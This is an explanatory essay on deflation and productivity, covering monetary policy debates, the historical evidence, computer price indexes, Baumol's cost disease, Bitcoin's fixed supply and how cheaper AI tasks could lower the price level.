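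The United States coped with falling prices in the late nineteenth century, but Sumner thinks real interest rates were higher then because the population was growing fast and industry was expanding. The gold standard also gave people some reason to expect prices to stop falling.

Sumner thinks that a central bank can reduce the problem by promising to make up for any shortfall, a policy known as level targeting. Suppose the target for total spending is 100 every year and spending drops to 95. The central bank has to bring spending back to 100, a rise of more than 5 percent, instead of accepting 95 as the new starting point. If firms believe the promise, they have less reason to cut investment, even when interest rates are zero.

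Under Sumner's plan, the central bank would first adopt a level target, then set policy so that the forecast matches the target, then move to a version of the productivity norm with near-zero inflation, and finally allow mild deflation. Sumner and Selgin agree that 2008 would have been a bad time to start, because people had signed loans and wage contracts expecting inflation, and banks were already under strain.

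### Buyers postpone purchases

If buyers expect prices to be lower next year, they may wait, and if many of them wait, spending falls and pushes prices down further. But a price fall of 2 percent a year is a weak reason to delay most purchases, because waiting a year to buy a £1,000 refrigerator saves £20 and means going without it for that year.

The machine example suggests a more general reply. A buyer who waits can also earn interest, so the total reward for waiting is the real interest rate. Under the productivity norm, £1,000 grows to £1,050 in a year while prices fall by about 4 percent. With stable prices, it grows to £1,092. Either way, a buyer who waits can get 9.2 percent more goods, so falling prices don't make waiting more attractive.

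This reply fails when interest rates are stuck at zero. Rates then can't fall to offset expected deflation, so each extra percentage point of deflation adds a point to the reward for waiting to buy. Postponed purchases are therefore mainly a danger when the central bank can't cut rates any further.

### Deflation usually comes from collapsing demand

Bernanke (2002), in *Deflation*, a speech to economists in Washington, gave the argument that many central bankers still use. He blamed nearly every case of deflation on "a collapse of aggregate demand", in which spending falls so far that firms have to keep cutting prices to find buyers. This leads to recession, unemployment and financial stress, which get worse if interest rates reach zero.

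Selgin would agree about deflation of that kind. A productivity norm requires the central bank to create money whenever spending drops, so it would have called for a large monetary expansion after 1929. He and Bernanke disagree about how a central bank should interpret a falling price index. Bernanke nearly always sees it as a sign of weak demand. Selgin would check whether total spending is on its target path. If it is, he would conclude that prices are falling because output is growing and that the central bank should do nothing.

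The distinction takes time to make. The first estimates of total spending arrive weeks after a quarter ends, and statisticians revise them later. Sumner accepts the distinction but still worries that talk of good deflation could make officials complacent. At a November 2008 conference, several members of a panel of right-leaning monetary economists seemed to him too relaxed about the danger of deflation.

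### Two tests of the historical record

Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, used data from 17 countries over more than 100 years to study how often falling prices have coincided with falling output. Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*, from an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, summarizes their method and figures.

They divided each country's history into five-year episodes and calculated average inflation and average output growth for each one. A deflation was an episode in which prices fell on average, and a depression was one in which output fell on average. From 1929 to 1934, all 16 countries with data had deflation, and eight had a depression. In the other episodes, they found 73 deflations, 65 of them without a depression, and 29 depressions, 21 of them without deflation.

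They also estimated how much lower output growth was when inflation was one percentage point lower.

| Episodes | Lower output growth per point of lower inflation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–34 only | 0.40 points | 0.28 |
| All except 1929–34 | 0.04 points | 0.03 |
| All | 0.08 points | 0.03 |
| Before the Second World War | 0.11 points | 0.04 |
| After the Second World War | −0.03 points | 0.04 |

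An estimate less than about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, could easily be due to chance. Even the estimate for 1929–34 is below that threshold, partly because it covers only 16 countries.

Mises Daily uses the estimate of 0.08 to argue that prices could fall by 30 percent a year while an economy kept growing. This goes far beyond the evidence, because the estimate averages over episodes with many different causes, and few of those episodes had price falls near that size.

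Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by the world's central banks, did a larger study, *The costs of deflations* (2015). They collected data on up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013, including house prices, share prices and debt. They counted a deflation as persistent if consumer prices were still below their peak five years later. Only four persistent deflations began after the Second World War: two in Japan, one in China and one in Hong Kong.

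Between the world wars, output per head grew 3.6 percentage points a year more slowly in the five years after a price peak than in the five years before it. Under the gold standard, growth was 0.6 points lower after the peak, and after 1945 it was 0.3 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The weak link between falling prices and slower growth in the full sample came mostly from the Great Depression.

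Slow growth was more strongly linked to falling asset prices than to falling consumer prices. In the full sample, total output growth over five years was about 10 percentage points lower after a peak in either house prices or share prices. Once the economists allowed for these peaks, the link between consumer price deflation and slower growth was no longer statistically significant, even between the wars.

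They also tested Fisher's debt deflation theory, that falling prices do the most harm when people owe a lot. High debt did not make falls in consumer prices more damaging, but an unusually large build-up of private credit made falls in house prices more damaging. To explain the difference, they compared the size of the losses. American homeowners and shareholders lost about $20 trillion in the crisis that began in 2008. Three years of 1 percent deflation would have added about $1.1 trillion to the real value of American debt, and creditors would have gained what debtors lost.

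This test was much weaker than the others. The debt data covered only five consumer price peaks between the wars, so the economists relied on the full sample and called the exercise exploratory. They also warned that debt was near record levels in 2015, so past episodes might be a poor guide.

### What these correlations can't show

Both studies report how output changed when prices fell, without separating deflations by cause. Suppose a country had ten deflations. In the five caused by better production, output grew by 3.5 percent a year. In the five caused by falling spending, it grew by 0.5 percent a year. Average growth across all ten was 2 percent. If output also grew by 2 percent in years of inflation, a researcher would find no link between deflation and growth, even though half of the deflations had done harm.

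Between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by about 18 percent and output by about 7 percent in the median country in the BIS study. In the United States, consumer prices fell by almost a quarter and output by almost a third. Deflation might have caused the fall in output, but bank failures and falling asset prices might have caused both the deflation and the fall in output.

Even after allowing for house and share prices, it is unclear how much deflation slows growth. Investors sell shares when they expect a slump, so a drop in share prices may predict slower growth without causing it. If falling consumer prices force borrowers to sell their homes, house prices fall too, and a calculation that holds house prices constant would understate the damage from deflation.

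Since 1945 central banks have usually acted to stop deflation, so most postwar deflations have been short and mild. The evidence contradicts the claim that falling prices always bring a slump, but it can't show what would happen if a central bank deliberately let prices fall for decades.

### Errors in old price data

More recent work questions the nineteenth-century price indexes, most of which statisticians calculated long afterwards from incomplete records. Kaufmann (2016) applied the same kind of shortcuts to modern data and found that they make inflation look more volatile and create deflations that never happened.

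Errors like these make a real link look weaker than it is. Suppose output grows by 4 percent in each of ten years of inflation and by 1 percent in each of ten years of deflation. If a faulty index puts three years of each kind in the wrong group, average growth appears to be 3.1 percent with inflation and 1.9 percent with deflation, a gap of 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.

Kaufmann corrected for the errors with instrumental variables, a method that uses a second measure related to true inflation but not to the index's errors. After the correction, real activity in the United States was substantially lower during nineteenth-century deflations, and the average shortfall was not significantly different from that of the Great Depression. In the published version, Kaufmann (2020) lists the BIS study among those that make many nineteenth-century deflations look harmless.

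This is a serious challenge to the benign view of the years from 1873 to 1896, at least for the United States. But it doesn't show that deflation caused the lower activity, since falling spending lowers both output and prices. "Not significantly different" can mean that the estimates are too imprecise to tell two quite different numbers apart. The growth in British real income after 1879 is harder to dismiss, because total spending was also rising.

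### Japan after 1998

Japan had the longest deflation of any large rich country since the Second World War. Share and land prices crashed in the early 1990s after a boom in lending, and the losses badly damaged the banks. Consumer prices began to fall in 1998 and had fallen only 4 percent by 2012, or about 0.3 percent a year.

The growth figures in *The costs of deflations* do not fit the idea that falling prices caused Japan's stagnation.

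| Growth over the whole period | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per head, 1991–2000 | 6% | 26% |
| Real GDP per head, 2000–2013 | 10% | about 12% |
| Real GDP per person of working age, 2000–2013 | over 20% | about 11% |

Japan's economy did worst in the 1990s, after the crash in asset prices and mostly before consumer prices began to fall. During the deflation, output per head grew almost as fast as in the United States, and output per person of working age grew faster. The last measure somewhat overstates Japan's performance, because it also rises when a larger share of people take jobs, including people over the usual working age.

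Sumner nevertheless called Japan a "nightmare scenario". He thought Japanese firms and workers would spend a few years adjusting to mild deflation, and then a recession would come and the Bank of Japan would not know how to stop prices from falling faster. With interest rates at zero and prices falling by 0.3 percent a year, the real interest rate could not go below 0.3 percent, however weak the economy was. With 2 percent inflation, a zero rate would have meant a real rate of about −2 percent.

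## Computers from the 1990s: cheaper technology, rising price level

American consumer prices kept rising during Japan's deflation, and they also rose while computer prices fell for more than four decades. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for computers bought by American households, firms and governments fell from 23,267 in 1978 to 95 in 2025, according to *Gross domestic purchases*, a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* shows only one annual fall in consumer prices since 1955, of 0.4 percent in 2009.

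| | Computer prices (2017 = 100) | Consumer prices (1983 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 23,267 | 65.2 |
| 1985 | 6,886 | 107.6 |
| 1995 | 1,766 | 152.4 |
| 2005 | 210 | 195.3 |
| 2015 | 105 | 237.0 |
| 2025 | 95 | 321.9 |

Over the whole period computers became 99.6 percent cheaper while consumer prices almost quintupled. Computer prices fell fastest from 1996 to 1998, by 25 to 28 percent a year, according to FRED's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)*. They have since nearly stopped falling. Computers were only 9 percent cheaper in 2025 than in 2015, and the prices of computers and related devices rose by 8.5 percent between June and September 2026, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers*.

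### Pricing a product that keeps improving

A $1,000 computer today is very different from a $1,000 computer in 1998, so statisticians can't simply compare the two prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the consumer price index (CPI), explains its approach in *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*. It sorts computers into high-end, mainstream and economy models and updates the definition of each group every six months. Its price collectors then switch to a newer model in the same group, even if the old one is still on sale. If they waited for old models to disappear, as they do with most products, their sample would soon consist of the worst computers in the shops.

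The bureau then estimates how much of the price difference comes from better parts. It keeps a monthly list of what manufacturers pay for processors, memory, hard drives, video cards and monitors. Suppose a laptop costs $800 and its replacement costs $820, but the new one has a faster processor and more memory, which together cost $100 more. The adjusted price is $820 − $100 = $720, so the index records a 10 percent fall although the actual price rose.

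Before 2003 the Bureau of Labor Statistics used hedonic regression, a statistical method that uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature. Its staff considered the estimates for chip speed unreliable and never applied them.

The official index therefore tracks the price of a given level of performance, not what people pay for a computer. If the changes in the laptop example happened every year for ten years, the index would fall by 65 percent, while a new laptop would cost about $1,024. Consumer prices for computers fell by 96 percent between December 1997 and August 2015, according to BLS, but nobody could buy a new computer in 2015 for 4 percent of what one had cost in 1997. For someone who mainly writes letters, the improvement was worth much less than a 96 percent price cut, and for someone who edits video it may have been worth more.

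Errors in these adjustments change how total spending is divided between prices and output, but not the total itself, which statisticians measure in money. If spending grows by 5 percent and measured output by 2 percent, measured inflation is about 3 percent. If the statisticians have missed half a point of better quality, output actually grew by 2.5 percent and inflation was about 2.5 percent. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that the standard measures miss a lot of quality improvement. In fast-changing industries, they found less inflation in consumer price indexes than in the producer and import price indexes that statisticians normally use to calculate output.

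Computers are also a small part of what households buy. In December 2025 they made up 0.293 percent of the consumer price index, according to the BLS. Even if their prices fell 25 percent in a year, as in the late 1990s, that would lower the whole index by only 0.07 percent. Computers must therefore lower the price level mostly by helping firms make other things more cheaply.

### How an inflation target offsets falling costs

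Labour productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2003, twice the rate of the previous two decades (Ferguson and Wascher, 2004, *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government*). Prices still rose because total spending grew faster than output.

The figures for 1999 show this most simply. Real output grew by 4.6 percent between the last quarter of 1998 and the last quarter of 1999, and the GDP price index rose by 1.6 percent, according to Garner, in *An Inflation Report for 1999*. The quantity equation gives the growth in total spending:

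1.046 × 1.016 = 1.063

Spending grew by 6.3 percent. If it had stayed constant while output still grew by 4.6 percent, the price level would have fallen by 4.4 percent.

Central banks now aim for a slowly rising price level. New Zealand's central bank introduced the first formal inflation target around 1990, and many others followed. The Federal Reserve did not announce its 2 percent target until 2012, although its policymakers had broadly agreed on 2 percent as a working goal at a July 1996 meeting, according to the transcript.

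Suppose a wave of cheaper production would lower inflation from 2 percent to 1 percent. A central bank that wants 2 percent sets its interest rate lower than it otherwise would. Households and firms borrow and spend more, firms compete harder for workers, and money wages rise faster. Firms whose own productivity has not improved have to raise their prices to cover the higher wages. Inflation returns to 2 percent, and the gain from the new technology reaches workers through their pay:

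money wage growth = inflation + growth in output per hour

Suppose workers' share of income stays the same and inflation is 2 percent. Money wages then grow by about 3.5 percent a year with the productivity growth of 1973–95, and by 5 percent with the productivity growth of 1995–2003.

Wolman (2026) argues in *Relative Price Shocks and Inflation* that the effect of a relative price change on inflation depends on monetary policy and is temporary unless policy makes it permanent. A sudden drop in computer prices could lower inflation for a year or two before the central bank responded, but it would lower inflation permanently only if the central bank accepted a lower inflation rate.

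### Baumol's cost disease

Some prices rose much faster than the average. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol had explained why, using live music as an example. Four musicians need as long to perform a string quartet today as they did two centuries ago, so their productivity has not grown. Their pay still has to rise roughly in line with everyone else's, because they could work elsewhere. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it applies to haircuts, child care, teaching and many other services.

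Nordhaus found that relative prices in American industries rose most where there was little technological progress. For example, from December 1997 to August 2015 the price of television sets fell by 94 percent, while the price of cable and satellite service rose by 80 percent, more than the 48 percent rise in consumer prices overall. Cable prices did not rise only because of Baumol's disease, though. Many customers had few providers to choose from, and the companies also paid more for programmes.

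The cost disease explains only why some prices rise compared with others, although it is sometimes given as the reason the price level rises. In the economy of 100 workers who each earn 50 a year, half now make goods and half provide services. Each worker produces 50 units a year, and each unit costs 1. Over ten years, productivity doubles in goods and stays the same in services.

| | Starting point | Fixed total spending | Stable prices | 2 percent inflation |
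|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money wage | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 81.3 |
| Price of a good | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Price of a service | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| Price of the original basket | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Total spending | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,667 | 8,125 |

After ten years, a service costs twice as much as a good in every case, and a worker can buy a third more of the original basket. If total spending is fixed, the money price of services stays the same. In the last column it rises by 63 percent because total spending has grown by 5 percent a year. Goods in that column are 19 percent cheaper, but a shopper who also saw the higher price of a haircut might reasonably conclude that technology had done little for the cost of living.

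The cost disease limits how far technology can lower the price level, even with fixed spending. The first doubling of productivity in goods lowers the price of the original basket by 25 percent, from 1 to 0.75. The second lowers it by 17 percent, to 0.625, and the third by 10 percent. The price can never fall below 0.50, because the services still cost as much as they did at the start.

Workers may also move towards services. If people always want equal numbers of goods and services, the first doubling of productivity in goods leaves 33 of 100 workers making goods and 67 providing services. After the second, 20 make goods and 80 provide services. Output of each rises by 33 percent the first time and by 20 percent the second, so equal advances in technology add less each time. Computers became so cheap that further price cuts hardly matter to most households, while rent, medical care and schooling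 take far more of their budgets.

### Greenspan's decision in 1996

To keep inflation stable, a central bank has to know how fast productivity is growing, but the official figures in the 1990s were badly wrong. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), by Kevin Kliesen and David Wheelock, describes how the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) raised the Fed's policy rate from 3 percent to 6 percent between February 1994 and early 1995 to prevent inflation. The FOMC then lowered the rate to 5.25 percent by early 1996 because forecasters expected growth to slow sharply.

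By the middle of 1996 growth was strong and unemployment was falling below 5.5 percent. Fed staff estimated that inflation would start to rise once unemployment fell below about 5.5 to 6 percent. In the second half of the year a substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise the interest rate.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, persuaded the committee to keep the federal funds rate at 5.25 percent. He thought computers were making firms more productive, so the economy could grow faster without inflation. He also thought workers were asking for smaller raises because they feared losing their jobs to automation.

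The statistics available at the time did not support him. According to the first estimates, annual productivity growth had slowed from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. With productivity growth of 0.4 percent, a 3.5 percent rise in money wages would add about 3.1 percent to the labour cost of each unit of output. Statisticians later revised the figures to 1.6 percent and 2.5 percent, so productivity growth had been speeding up. With growth of 2.5 percent, the same wage rise would add only 1 percent.

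*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) uses transcripts of the committee's meetings to show that Greenspan came to distrust the aggregate data and looked instead at individual industries, especially manufacturing. Anderson and Kliesen point out that this could have gone wrong, because many industries mostly make parts and materials that don't appear directly in GDP. Other economists took far longer to change their minds. Private forecasters in a regular Fed survey kept their estimate of long-run productivity growth at 1.5 percent until 2000, when they raised it to about 2.5 percent.

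Events supported Greenspan. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell gradually in 1996 and 1997, and unemployment fell to 4.7 percent by December 1997. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Fed, has cited the episode as a precedent for AI.

Greenspan never proposed letting the price level fall. He argued for allowing spending to grow faster because the economy could produce more, and doing so offset part of the effect of technology on prices. Under a productivity norm, spending growth would not have responded to the change in productivity growth. Consumer prices kept rising, but more slowly (disinflation), by 2.3 percent in 1997 and 1.6 percent in 1998.

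Policy was also tighter than the story suggests. The committee did not lower its rate as inflation fell, so the real rate rose to about 3 percent in 1997, roughly its level at the peak of the 1994–95 tightening. In March 1997 the committee raised the policy rate by a quarter of a point because of "persisting strength in demand". It did not cut the rate until late 1998, after a debt crisis in Asia, a Russian default and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

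Kliesen and Wheelock call this policy relatively tight. Whether it was tight depends on the neutral interest rate, which tends to rise in a productivity boom because investment becomes more profitable. Unemployment kept falling, and output grew 4.6 percent in 1999, so a real rate of 3 percent did not stop spending from growing quickly.

Anderson and Kliesen found that the committee gradually changed its view of the boom. At first its members welcomed faster productivity growth because it lowered costs. Later they worried that it would raise demand before it raised supply. Firms were buying a lot of new equipment, and higher expected profits had pushed up share prices, which made households feel richer and spend more. By 1999 and 2000, Greenspan and others were warning that this extra spending could cause inflation.

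### How much of the low inflation came from productivity

Consumer price inflation averaged 3.1 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.5 percent from 1996 to 2000, based on the Minneapolis Fed's table. This fall of 0.6 percentage points was less than half the rise in productivity growth, which was about 1.5 points. Much of the remaining productivity gain went into pay. In 1998 hourly compensation rose by 5.3 percent, while consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent.

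Some of the fall in inflation had nothing to do with computers. Garner lists strong competition from imports, spare factory capacity at home and abroad, and cheaper oil. Consumer energy prices fell 9.2 percent in 1998 and rose 11.2 percent in 1999. Early in 1999 some commentators feared deflation, but a few months later they were worried about inflation again. In 1999 the BLS also changed the formula for much of the consumer price index, which was expected to lower reported inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

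Economists at the time disagreed about whether the productivity gains were widespread or even real. Productivity usually jumps when an economy recovers from a recession, because firms can produce more with the staff they already have. Robert Gordon, whom Garner cites, thought the whole acceleration could be explained by this effect, changes in measurement, and rapid progress in making computers. But productivity kept growing during the recession of 2001, when it would normally have fallen, and grew by more than 4 percent in both 2002 and 2003. Anderson and Kliesen note that later data confirmed a lasting shift.

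Gordon's point about concentration has held up better in manufacturing. Atalay and colleagues found that a few computer-related industries accounted for nearly all of manufacturing's measured growth in total factor productivity since 1987, and for the slowdown after the 2000s.

### Prices in the industries that became more productive

The link between productivity and prices is clearer in individual industries. In the industries where the St. Louis Fed found relative declines in producer price inflation, strong productivity growth sometimes coincided with new technologies. The computer industry is an extreme example. According to BLS, its producer prices fell by 22.3 percent in 1996, 21.6 percent in 1997, 26.6 percent in 1998 and 19.7 percent in 1999. BLS attributed the 1999 drop to better components and price competition among manufacturers.

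To find out whether productivity also lowers prices overall, economists need some estimate of how prices would have moved without it.

Andrade, Barbiero and Silva (2026), in the Boston Fed study *How Much Did Labor Productivity Gains Offset the Inflationary Impact*, tried to estimate how far productivity gains offset the inflation caused by the American tariffs of 2025. The average tariff on imports rose from about 2.5 percent to about 10 percent, which increased firms' costs. Labour productivity grew faster in the industries whose costs rose most because of tariffs. Firms in those industries kept output steady with fewer hours of work, which reduced the pressure to raise prices. Net of the productivity gains, tariffs added about 0.5 percentage points to core consumer inflation, according to Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026).

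The study does not show that new technology was responsible. The economists suggest that firms may have invested in equipment to save on labour, or that firms relying on expensive imports may have closed. If the weakest firms close, average productivity rises even though no firm has improved. Recent work at the New York Fed found that firms passed a large share of the tariffs on to consumers.

### Booth's argument that credit hid the deflation

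The Canadian technology entrepreneur Jeff Booth thinks that policymakers were wrong to offset falling costs at all. In his 2020 book *The Price of Tomorrow*, he argued that technology naturally lowers prices, and does so faster as it spreads from computing to the rest of the economy. In his view, governments and central banks resist this because their economies depend on debts that become harder to repay when prices fall. They therefore keep interest rates low to encourage borrowing, which raises spending and keeps prices from falling. Borrowers then owe more, so policymakers have even more reason to fear deflation. Cheap credit also pushes up the prices of houses and shares, which benefits people who already own them.

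The quantity equation supports the core of this claim. Suppose total spending per hour of work had stayed constant from 1995 to 2003, while productivity grew by 3 percent a year as it actually did. Prices would have fallen by about 21 percent over the eight years:

1 / 1.03⁸ = 0.79

Consumer prices instead rose by 21 percent. In 2003 they were about 53 percent higher than if spending per hour had stayed constant. The figure is rough because the productivity data cover businesses and the consumer price index covers what households buy. But growth in spending clearly hid a substantial fall in production costs.

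By the same calculation, the hidden deflation was about 3 percent a year in one of the best periods for productivity in recent decades, and nearer 1.5 percent in the two decades before. Computers became 25 percent cheaper a year, but the average product did not come close to that rate. Booth expects technology to spread to everything, which would close the gap. So far, computers fit Baumol's account better, since the price of computing collapsed while many services hardly became more productive.

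Booth's comparison of debt growth with output growth is also a misleading guide to how much credit the economy needs. World debt has risen by several times as many dollars as annual world output since 2000, but debt is a total that builds up over many years, while output is an amount per year. A household that earns $50,000 a year and takes out a $200,000 mortgage did not need $4 of debt to produce each $1 of income.

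Much borrowing also pays for things that already exist. If someone borrows 300,000 to buy an old house, the seller receives the money and debt rises by 300,000, but spending on new output may not change. Such credit can raise house prices without offsetting any fall in the prices of goods. This supports Booth's complaint about asset owners, but it also means the growth of debt can't measure how much deflation policymakers prevented.

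Workers still gained through higher pay when the deflation was offset, and savers who earned interest were mostly protected, but people who held cash lost. A dollar bill from 1995 bought 83 percent as much in 2003, but with constant spending per hour it would have bought 27 percent more than in 1995. Booth's argument is strongest for people who keep their savings in cash or in accounts that pay almost no interest. These people are often poorer than those who own shares or houses.

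### Money with a fixed supply

Booth has become a prominent supporter of Bitcoin, a digital currency released in 2009 under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. A network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns each coin. Computers that add entries to the record earn newly created coins, and this reward halves about every four years. The total cannot exceed 21 million coins unless users agree to change the rules. About 20 million already exist, and the number now grows by less than 1 percent a year.

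Supporters argue that no government or bank could create more of this money to offset technological progress. If everyone used it, each coin would buy more as production got cheaper, and ordinary savers would benefit without buying shares or property. New money would also stop going first to banks and their borrowers, as it does when a central bank buys bonds.

The equation supports only part of this. A cap on the number of coins fixes M, but prices depend on total spending, MV. Suppose a country uses 20 million bitcoins as its only money, people spend each coin five times a year, and output is 100 million baskets, so a basket costs 1 bitcoin. Output then grows by 3 percent a year. The table shows the price of a basket after one year if velocity stays the same, and over two years if people become nervous and then regain confidence.

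| | Velocity | Total spending (million bitcoins) | Output (million baskets) | Price of a basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| After one year, steady demand for money | 5.0 | 100 | 103 | 0.97 |
| After one year, nervous holders | 4.3 | 86 | 103 | 0.83 |
| After two years, confidence returns | 5.0 | 100 | 106.1 | 0.94 |

Better technology lowers prices by about 3 percent a year. The scare lowers them by 17 percent in its first year, and the recovery then raises them by 13 percent. A central bank following Selgin's productivity norm would have increased the money supply by about 16 percent during the scare and withdrawn the extra money afterwards. Nobody can do this when the money supply is capped, so prices, wages and debts have to absorb the whole change.

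A fall in velocity of this size is realistic. In the first 14 months of the slump that began in August 1929, American velocity dropped by about 14 percent, while the money stock shrank only slightly. Keeping the money stock from shrinking would have prevented only a small part of that fall in spending, but it would have helped much more in the next three years.

One bitcoin traded for about $67,000 in November 2021 and about $16,000 a year later. American consumer prices rose by about 7 percent over the same period, so a basket of goods that cost 1 bitcoin at the start cost about 4.5 at the end. The number of coins grew by less than 2 percent. Demand for them collapsed, and because the supply could not shrink in response, their purchasing power fell by more than three quarters.

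Supporters reply that bitcoin is still young and that its price will become steadier as more people hold it. That is plausible, because much of the demand so far has come from people betting on its price, and demand would change more slowly if people used it for wages and shopping. But almost everyone in the country already used dollars in the 1929–30 example, so wide use does not by itself keep demand steady.

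Falling prices encouraged gold mining, which gave gold a partial safeguard that bitcoin lacks. If the value of bitcoin rises, more computers compete to earn new coins, but the network adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks to keep the supply on schedule. Supporters trust the cap for this reason, but it also means the supply can't respond to a sudden increase in demand.

A capped currency would not necessarily end credit creation. Banks could accept bitcoin deposits and lend most of them out, and if people used their deposits to pay for things, the broad money supply would grow, as it did under the gold standard. In a panic, depositors would want actual coins, banks would have to call in loans, and no central bank could create coins to lend to them. Banks could avoid this by keeping every deposited coin, but then they could lend only what savers agreed to tie up.

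For now, shops do not set their prices in bitcoin. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021, but most prices there remained in US dollars, and in 2025 its legislature ended the obligation for businesses to accept it. In a dollar economy, a coin's purchasing power equals its dollar price divided by the dollar price level. The coin's price depends on how much other people will pay for it, and cheaper production lowers the price level only as far as the Federal Reserve allows.

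## AI since 2022: how cheaper tasks could reach the price index

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the prices of some AI services have fallen by more than 90 percent in a year, while computer prices never fell by more than 28 percent in a year. But households spend very little on AI directly, so it has to lower the price level mainly by making other things cheaper to produce, as computers did. The size of the effect depends on how much work AI takes on, how much it lowers the cost of that work, and how much of the saving firms pass on to buyers.

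### The price of a fixed level of performance

Developers usually charge businesses for a language model by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Models improve so quickly that comparing the price of this year's best model with last year's is misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead picked fixed scores on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and measured how quickly the price of reaching those scores fell over three years.

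The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Depending on the benchmark and the score to be matched, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that model prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years, a fall of 47 percent a year, and the price of mid-tier models halved every 1.55 years, a fall of 36 percent a year. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity about every two years, the fall would be 29 percent a year. A price that halves every 1.10 years falls only 44-fold in six years, so some prices must have fallen much faster than these averages.

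These prices are adjusted for quality, as in the official index for computers, so a business that switches to the best new model every few months may pay about as much per token as before.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer 10,000 customer emails a month, and each email takes 20,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the monthly bill is $2,000. A year later, the price of the same performance has fallen 90 percent to $1 per million tokens, so the same emails would cost $200. But the company now also uses the model for contracts and software, which brings its total to 3 billion tokens a month and raises its bill by 50 percent to $3,000.

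Newer models also use more tokens for each task, because they work through hard problems in many steps before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this expense will last, because a developer pays to train a model once for all its customers, but somebody has to pay for computing each time a customer uses it. Epoch AI published a reply agreeing that the hardest new tasks can be expensive at first, but predicting that the cost will fall quickly, as it has for earlier capabilities.

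A company's total costs can fall even as its AI bill rises. If it spends an extra $1,000 on tokens and saves $10,000 in wages for the same work, its total costs fall by $9,000. The price level depends on total costs, so neither the token price nor the AI bill is enough to predict it.

### What a cheaper task costs

Tokens are often a tiny part of what a task costs. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word, so a 500-word page costs $50. A model can read and translate the page using about 1,500 tokens, which cost 1.5 cents at $10 per million. The client then pays the translator $20 to check the draft, which brings the total to $20.02, a saving of 60 percent. If tokens became 99 percent cheaper, the client would save less than 2 cents more. The saving can grow much further only if the model becomes reliable enough for the translator to check less of its work.

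Trials in other jobs have found a wide range of savings. Yang and An (2026), in *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行*, a commentary in the Chinese financial daily Yicai on AI's early effect on inflation, summarise several of them. Coding assistants made software developers about 55.8 percent faster at routine tasks. Customer service became 14 percent more efficient, which cuts the labour cost of each case by about 12 percent:

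1 − 1 / 1.14 = 0.12

Beginners gained the most. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, people who relied on it did up to 25 percent worse because they had to check its mistakes and redo the work.

These trials tested models from 2023 or earlier, which suggested a reply or a few lines of code for a person to use. Models have improved a lot since, so the results are a poor guide to what a firm could save in 2026. They still show how much the saving varies between tasks and workers.

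### From tasks to the price level

Three numbers link the cost of tasks to the price level:

fall in the price level = share of costs in affected tasks × saving on those tasks × pass-through

Suppose AI affects tasks that account for 20 percent of the cost of producing everything, lowers the cost of those tasks by 30 percent, and firms pass on 70 percent of the saving:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.042

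The price level ends up 4.2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If the change takes ten years, annual inflation is about 0.4 percentage points lower during that time. If inflation would have been 2 percent, for example, it is 1.6 percent instead, so prices still rise.

Once AI has taken over these tasks, inflation returns to its earlier rate unless the savings grow or AI spreads to new tasks. If AI took over the tasks in three years instead of ten, inflation would be about 1.4 percentage points lower for those three years.

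The result is very sensitive to the three numbers, as the table shows.

| Share of costs | Saving | Pass-through | Fall in the price level | Per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 70% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 70% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Adoption matters too. Only 5 to 7 percent of American and European firms have built AI deeply into their main production processes, according to Yang and An. If 6 percent of the affected work in the example has changed so far, the price level is only about 0.25 percent lower:

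0.042 × 0.06 = 0.0025

AI's effect on prices is too small to detect in a price index that rises by 3 percent a year. Large firms may have adopted AI earlier than small ones, in which case the share of work affected is higher than the share of firms using it.

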